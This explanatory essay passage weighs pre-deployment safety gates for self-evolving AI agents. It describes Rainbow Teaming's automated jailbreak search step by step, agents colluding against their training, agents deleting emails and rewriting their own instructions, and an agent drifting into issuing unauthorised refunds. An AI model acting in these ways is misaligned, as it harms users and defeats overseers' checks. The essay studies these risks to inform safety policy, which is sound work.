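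Drift can also go unnoticed for a long time. The customer-service agent that learned to hand out refunds had behaved safely for more than 50 rounds, so its early users would have had nothing to report. Suppose a harmful habit takes three months to develop, and a company starts with 100 users. If the number of users doubles every month, 800 people have the agent when the first case appears. If it grows tenfold, 100,000 do, and many of their agents may be developing the same habit.

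A company may find it hard to withdraw an agent once users depend on it. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, too much depends on it, and change is slow and expensive. The dilemma could be worse for self-evolving agents because each user's agent builds up its own memories and tools, so a user who gives it up also loses what it has learned over months.

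Sheth and colleagues add that people's values may shift as they see more of a system's products. People may come to regard harmful products as normal, and fewer would then want to withdraw the system.

However, the dilemma doesn't show that developers should wait. Nobody learns what an agent does in ordinary use while it stays in the laboratory, so even a long wait may teach people little. Hughes and colleagues, who cite Collingridge, want decision-makers to be ready to change the rules quickly and after the fact, and to balance the need for information against the danger that harmful products become entrenched. This favours releases that a company can reverse. For example, a company that replaces its booking system with an agent could keep the old system running for a year.

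### Learning from use

Requiring full evidence before deployment is circular, because some of that evidence exists only after deployment. Users bring tasks that testers didn't think of, and a self-evolving agent changes in response to them. More testing of the same kind wouldn't help much. When OpenAI gave employees limited access to its long-running model, they soon found kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed.

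Simulation can fill part of the gap. In June 2026, OpenAI published a post on predicting a model's behaviour before release by simulating its deployment, replaying recorded user interactions. AI Agent Store's *Ethics & Safety Weekly AI News* (2026) warns that such replays can't easily estimate very rare but catastrophic behaviour. It recommends adding adversarial tests, outside audits and a cautious rollout that starts under human supervision and adds permissions in small steps. Replays are also limited for self-evolving agents, because the recorded users were responding to an earlier system and can't react to what the agent has since become.

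The circularity disappears if safety only has to be shown before *large-scale* deployment, because a small trial can then provide some of the evidence. But the trial has to last longer than the agent's behavior takes to drift. The company with 100 users would have caught the harmful habit at that scale if it had waited three months before adding more.

The worst thing a single agent could do also has to be tolerable, because a small trial limits the number of agents but not the power of each one. A company can reasonably let 100 volunteers try an agent that might send embarrassing emails, but it can't reasonably let even one person try one that might help make a pathogen.

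### Open-ended search as a safety tool

A halt to further development could also hold back research that makes AI safer. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, adapted MAP-Elites to find prompts that get harmful answers out of a chatbot. Their grid had 100 cells, one for each combination of ten kinds of harm (such as criminal planning) and ten styles of attack (such as role play). The program filled the grid with prompts and then repeated these steps:

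1. It picked a stored prompt at random and chose a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose prompts worked badly.
2. A language model rewrote the prompt to suit the new cell. The program discarded rewrites that were too similar to the original.
3. The target chatbot answered the new prompt.
4. Another language model compared that answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. Whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer took the cell.

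After 2,000 rounds, about 92 per cent of the stored prompts worked against small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and 98 per cent worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, with GPT-4 judging the answers. These models are now old, but the team's next step is still relevant to designing a pre-deployment gate.

They ran the search 15 times against the small Llama 2 model and collected 1,500 prompts. They trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the runs, then tested it on the 300 prompts from the other three. They also ran a fresh search against the retrained model.

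| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success of 300 unseen prompts from the old searches | 92% | 0.3% |
| Success of a different attack method, PAIR | 14% | 0% |
| Success of prompts from a fresh search | 92% | 39% |
| Score on school mathematics problems | 22.4% | 21.9% |

The 300 stored prompts came from searches against the old model, while the fresh search could adapt to the new one. A developer who relied on the stored prompts would therefore have thought the problem almost solved. Using the same list of attacks at every gate may make a model look much safer than it is.

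Samvelyan and colleagues expected more rounds of searching and training to make the model more robust. In their 2025 version, Sheth and colleagues cite two other groups that also used MAP-Elites to generate attacks and train models against them. Sheth and colleagues also suggest, but don't report testing, an open-ended system that deliberately looks for new kinds of harmful artifact. People could then measure how close another system was getting to those artifacts and step in before it reached them.

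Rainbow Teaming has clear limits as a safety tool for open-ended agents. It tested chatbots that didn't change between rounds, and its fixed grid covered only ten kinds of harm. Attackers could also use its results. On average, the prompts worked about half as often on other models as on the original target. Prompts developed against Llama 3 worked on GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, 66 per cent of the time when the model had four chances to answer. The experiment is a good reason to let researchers develop open-ended search in isolation, with the results kept secure, but it is not a reason to release an open-ended agent early.

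### Can agents keep one another in line?

Developers might not have to foresee every danger if groups of agents restrained their own members. In *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation*, Lai, Potter and colleagues (2024) tested this with ten agents, all running on Claude 2.1. For 30 rounds, the agents could invite one another to talk. They had no assigned roles, topics or goals, and they gradually settled into small circles that talked about different things.

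Pairs of agents then played a game. Each player has \$100 and decides how much of it to put into a shared pot, which grows by 30 per cent before the players split it equally. If both put in everything, each ends up with \$130. If one puts in everything and the other puts in nothing, the first ends up with \$65 and the second with \$165, so a selfish player contributes nothing.

The researchers planted a player that always put in nothing. They measured how much other agents contributed before and after meeting it:

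| Agent that met the selfish player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier conversations | \$72.50 | \$34.00 |
| Member of the group, first set | \$100.00 | \$79.75 |
| Member of the group, second set | \$100.00 | \$86.75 |

Among agents with no earlier conversations, an agent that played against one of the disappointed players cut its own contribution from \$80 to \$27. This effect disappeared in the group.

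The agents from the group did resist a bad example better, but the reason is less clear. The comparison agents had never talked to anyone, so perhaps any long record of friendly conversation would have had the same effect. Lai and colleagues found that their agents were relentlessly positive, even sycophantic, which they attribute to how developers train the models. Trust in a particular partner doesn't explain the result well either. Two agents that had never talked to each other gave \$97 on average, while two that had talked often gave \$87.80. The experiment also covered only two small sets of agents, from one group of ten.

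Agents that cooperate with one another aren't necessarily safe for people. In Han and colleagues' collusion game, agents learned to act together and did what the researchers had trained them not to do. Joining a cartel takes much the same trust as putting money into a shared pot. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a group of agents could develop values that conflict with human ones. They also warn that harmful agents could become central to a group or outnumber the rest, and that a trusted member that turned on the others could do more damage than an outsider. A developer who wanted to rely on self-regulation would therefore have to test it first, like any other safeguard.

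### Weak enforcement and lost discoveries

Some safeguards can work on open-ended systems, as fixed limits on payments show. Sheth and colleagues mention the view that these systems are inherently uncontrollable, which would make safety mechanisms futile. If that were true, it would be a reason not to release the systems at all.

A more practical worry is that careful developers can't control careless ones. If one company waits a year and its rival doesn't, the public may face nearly the same risk, and the careful company loses customers. A rule for every company would help if only a few could run these systems, as Sheth and colleagues wrote in 2025. But many small companies could afford a search like the Darwin Gödel Machine's. That search used models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so regulators could have reached it through those two companies. They would have more trouble reaching someone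 who downloaded an open model and ran it privately. A pre-deployment safety rule for large developers would miss that person, but it would still cover many of the releases that reach millions of people.

Other critics would postpone most safety work until open-ended systems become capable enough to do serious harm. This would save effort if the systems never became that capable. But safety research takes years, and agents that are far from fully open-ended have already deleted people's emails and rewritten their own instructions.

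Delaying deployment also harms people. An open-ended search might find a new drug, and if it were delayed by a year, some patients would die in that time. Hughes and colleagues add that people may need open-ended discovery to manage the risks of superhuman AI itself, much as societies developed new institutions when people became more capable. Sheth and colleagues concede that putting safety first might slow progress. They would accept more risk in games and art than in drug discovery or medical diagnosis.

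Requiring safety before deployment needn't delay most of these discoveries. An isolated search can propose a drug without permission to make it, and people can test the drug as they would any other. The loss is greater when an agent can make a discovery only by acting in the world, such as by running thousands of experiments without waiting for a person to approve each one.

### Safety and open-endedness in tandem

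Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone could finish the safety work first, because the right safeguards may depend on how the system works. They therefore want researchers to pursue safety and open-endedness "in tandem". The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers, for example, had to run the search to learn that hiding the checking program from the agents was not enough.

This is a strong argument against halting all further development, but it doesn't support releasing systems freely. Hughes and colleagues treat human understanding and guidance as minimum requirements, and they don't think anyone should try to build a powerful open-ended system without them. They would probably agree with Sheth and colleagues that nobody should release such a system to the public.

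The two groups seem to disagree more about failures that nobody can foresee. Hughes and colleagues point out that people and AI systems could cause new problems together even if each were safe alone. For instance, two open-ended systems might stop each other from producing anything new, which would leave society less able to respond to the next problem. If some failures are inevitable, people will have to solve them as they arise. Hughes and colleagues draw on the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that new knowledge always brings new problems but that people can solve them. They want systems whose safety improves after each failure, a quality the writer Nassim Taleb calls "anti-fragile".

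Even if people can solve every problem eventually, they may not solve it in time. Solving failures as they arise is reasonable only when people notice them early and can survive them. A company can learn a lot from an agent that wrongly refunds 200 customers, because the loss is small and the company can see it. If an agent helps release a virus, learning from the failure comes too late to help the people already infected.

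### Three agents compared

Much of the disagreement depends on which agent people have in mind. Suppose an agent would bring an average benefit of $b$ per month, and a gate would delay its release by $d$ months. The agent has a probability $p$ of being seriously unsafe, the gate would catch a share $c$ of unsafe agents, and releasing an unsafe one would cause a loss of $L$. On average, the gate is worth the delay if

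$$c\,p\,L > d\,b$$

If there is a 5 per cent chance that the agent is unsafe, and the gate catches half of such agents but takes three months, the gate justifies its delay only if $L$ is more than 120 months of benefits. If the gate takes only a week, $L$ needs to be more than about nine months of benefits. A small trial before wide release reduces $L$ only if the harm grows with the number of users.

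| Agent | Possible harm | Can people undo it? | Does a small trial limit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated theorem search | Wasted computing, or a theorem with a dangerous use | Yes, until someone publishes the theorem | Hardly matters |
| Coding agent | Lost work, leaked data, insecure software | Lost work usually, leaked data never | Mostly |
| Laboratory agent | A dangerous substance or organism | Perhaps not | No, one agent may be enough |

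For the theorem search, $L$ is close to zero while the results stay in a file, so the search doesn't need a safety check first. Only someone who took "before further development" literally would want to stop it. Publishing the results might need a check, because a theorem that led to a fast way of factoring large numbers would weaken much of the encryption people use today, and nobody could unpublish it.

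For a coding agent, $L$ depends on the agent's permissions and reach. If one team uses the agent and keeps good backups, a bad version might lose the team a few days' work, and a three-month gate would be excessive. If the agent can read customers' data or writes code for millions of machines, the same gate could easily be worthwhile. People who accept the same figures for these risks should mostly agree about what to do. People currently disagree because nobody knows how quickly such agents drift or how many unsafe ones a gate would catch.

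A laboratory agent might design biological experiments and control the robots that carry them out. Sheth and colleagues would bar such an agent from potentially catastrophic actions as long as nobody can predict the results, and suggest using realistic simulations instead. A developer could also hand over control in steps, with a separate safety check before each new permission. The agent might at first only propose experiments, then run approved ones with harmless materials, and much later choose its own. Scientists could benefit from the agent's ideas from the start.

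People could agree on every fact about an agent and still disagree about whether to release it. Suppose an agent would save 500 lives a year by speeding up research, but has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of starting an epidemic that kills 10 million people. That risk amounts to an average of 100 deaths a year, so on average the agent would save more people than it killed. Some people would release it for that reason. Others would say that no company may impose even a small risk of an epidemic on people who never agreed to it. More testing can't resolve that disagreement, which is a good reason to consult the public, as Sheth and colleagues suggest.
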